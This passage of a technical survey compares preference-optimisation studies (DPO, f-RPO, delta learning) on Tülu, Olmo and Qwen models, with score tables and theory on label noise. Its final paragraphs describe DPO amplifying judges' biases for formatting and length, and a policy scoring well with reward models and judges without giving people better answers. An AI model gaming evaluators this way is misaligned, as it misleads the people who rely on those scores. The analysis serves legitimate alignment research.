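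Most of f-RPO's advantage came from its loss. Using whole lists instead of pairs made little difference by itself. With the same number of updates, list-based PL-DPO had a correlation of 0.113 on the smallest model and 0.453 at 7B, compared with 0.100 and 0.448 for ordinary DPO.

### Preferred quality or the gap

Two studies from 2025 started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and drew different conclusions about which answer in a preference pair matters. Pan and colleagues credit the quality of the preferred answer. For each prompt, they ranked five answers by quality with a reward model. Training with the best answer as preferred and the worst as rejected gave an AlpacaEval score of 36.5. Using the second-best answer as the rejected one lowered the score to 33.6, and using a low-quality answer as the preferred one lowered it to 25.8.

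The second change also narrows the gap between the two answers, so it can't separate the two explanations. Six further datasets come closer to doing so:

| Reward of preferred answers | Gap to rejected answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The score fell whenever the quality of the preferred answers fell. With the same preferred answers, a wider quality gap between preferred and rejected answers added only 0.8 or 1.4 points.

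Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the gap in quality between two answers can be enough to improve a model even when both are worse than what it already writes. They first showed this effect with the number of bold headings in a reply. A small Llama model averaged 5.9 headings. Fine-tuning it on replies with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1.

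The main experiment used no judge, and the answer from the larger of two small models was always treated as the preferred one. The table gives average scores over 11 tests.

| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
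| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several, many much stronger | 63.0 |

The third pair of models matched the original data, which relied on models of 70 billion parameters or more and on GPT-4o as judge. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the preferred answers of weaker models lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

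Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. The trained model's scores rose as the gap between the paired models grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training it to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse, although the preferred answers were the best available. Both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely during training, so the model may have learned to avoid good behaviour.

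The two groups' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of the preferred responses matters while it is well below the trained model's own level, and Pan and colleagues agree that DPO needs some quality gap between preferred and rejected responses. The groups also emphasised different tests. Across Pan's six datasets, AlpacaEval scores ranged from 21.3 to 33.0, but GSM8K scores ranged only from 78.0 to 81.3. An average over 11 tests would dilute an effect found mainly in chat quality.

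They do disagree about whether a model can surpass its preferred answers. Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect much better answers, and offer a theorem that DPO can't raise the probability of a good answer missing from the data. The four-answer example is consistent with this. One DPO step of size 1 that prefers the wrong answer C to the worse D raises the probability of C to 0.66 and lowers that of the correct answers from 0.30 to 0.24. Delta learning can work only if, through the network's shared parameters, learning to prefer C to D also makes better answers more likely. Geng and colleagues prove that this can happen in logistic regression, because the difference between a better and a worse teacher points partly towards the true parameters, and with many dimensions the teachers' other errors seldom reinforce the student's.

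The quality of the rejected answers can also matter. If preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently, DPO's optimum depends on the ratio of their distributions. With the preferred and rejected collections used earlier for the divergence losses, DPO with β = 1 gives a correct share of 0.83. If the rejected answers get worse, with C's share falling from 0.55 to 0.11 and D's rising from 0.36 to 0.80, the correct share falls to 0.51 because training no longer penalises C, the plausible mistake, often enough.

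### Delta learning in practice

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses delta learning for its reasoning models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three training stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the DPO pairs use reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B as the preferred responses and traces from Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones.

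The Instella team reused these pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Plain DPO made the model less accurate than it was after fine-tuning. DPO worked once the team switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly over the sub-networks. The same recipe had not harmed a model without sub-networks, so the pairs probably did not cause the drop in accuracy.

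*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious objection. When one model generates all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones, any difference in their tendencies predicts the label. If the first uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, a classifier that checks only for bullet points labels 70% of answers correctly. More data from the same two models does not remove this correlation. Drawing answers from a pool of models weakens it, because a model with a given tendency then sometimes generates the rejected answer.

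Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the same prompts with different sets of answers. The original data, built using many models and a judge, raised the model's average on four tests by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. For six other models, data from Qwen3-4B paired with Qwen3-0.6B also gave worse results than the original data. By contrast, in earlier work by Geng and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 55.0 with data from a single pair of Qwen models and 54.8 with its original preference data. The two studies differed in the models they trained and the models that generated the answers, so it remains unclear how widely delta learning works. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) adds that even a clear gap between two generators is a poor guide to an individual pair of answers, since the difference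 in quality varies greatly from prompt to prompt.

### Labels without a certain truth

Preference labels are much noisier than correctness labels for mathematical answers. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. Their own rule, which prefers the larger model's answer, agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) warns that updates push a policy towards worse answers when labels are wrong more often than right. It discusses, as one remedy, dropping pairs in which a reward model scores the rejected answer at least as high as the preferred one, but the reward model can also be wrong.

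Training can exaggerate a judge's consistent tastes, while random errors only weaken the preference it learns. Curci and colleagues report that language-model judges are swayed by length, formatting and similarity to their own writing, among other things. Suppose a judge picks the better-formatted of two otherwise equal answers 65% of the time, which is odds of 1.86 to 1. At DPO's optimum, the model's initial odds of producing that answer rather than the other are multiplied by 1.86 to the power 1/β, or nearly 500 when β = 0.1. Real training stops well before this optimum, but the 81 bold headings show the same tendency.

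The tests are also affected by the lack of a ground truth for which answer is better. Reward models sorted the answers in both Pan and colleagues' experiments and the f-RPO experiments, and language models later judged the chat replies. A policy that had learned biases shared by the reward models and the judges would score well without giving people better answers. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts only for the effect of length.
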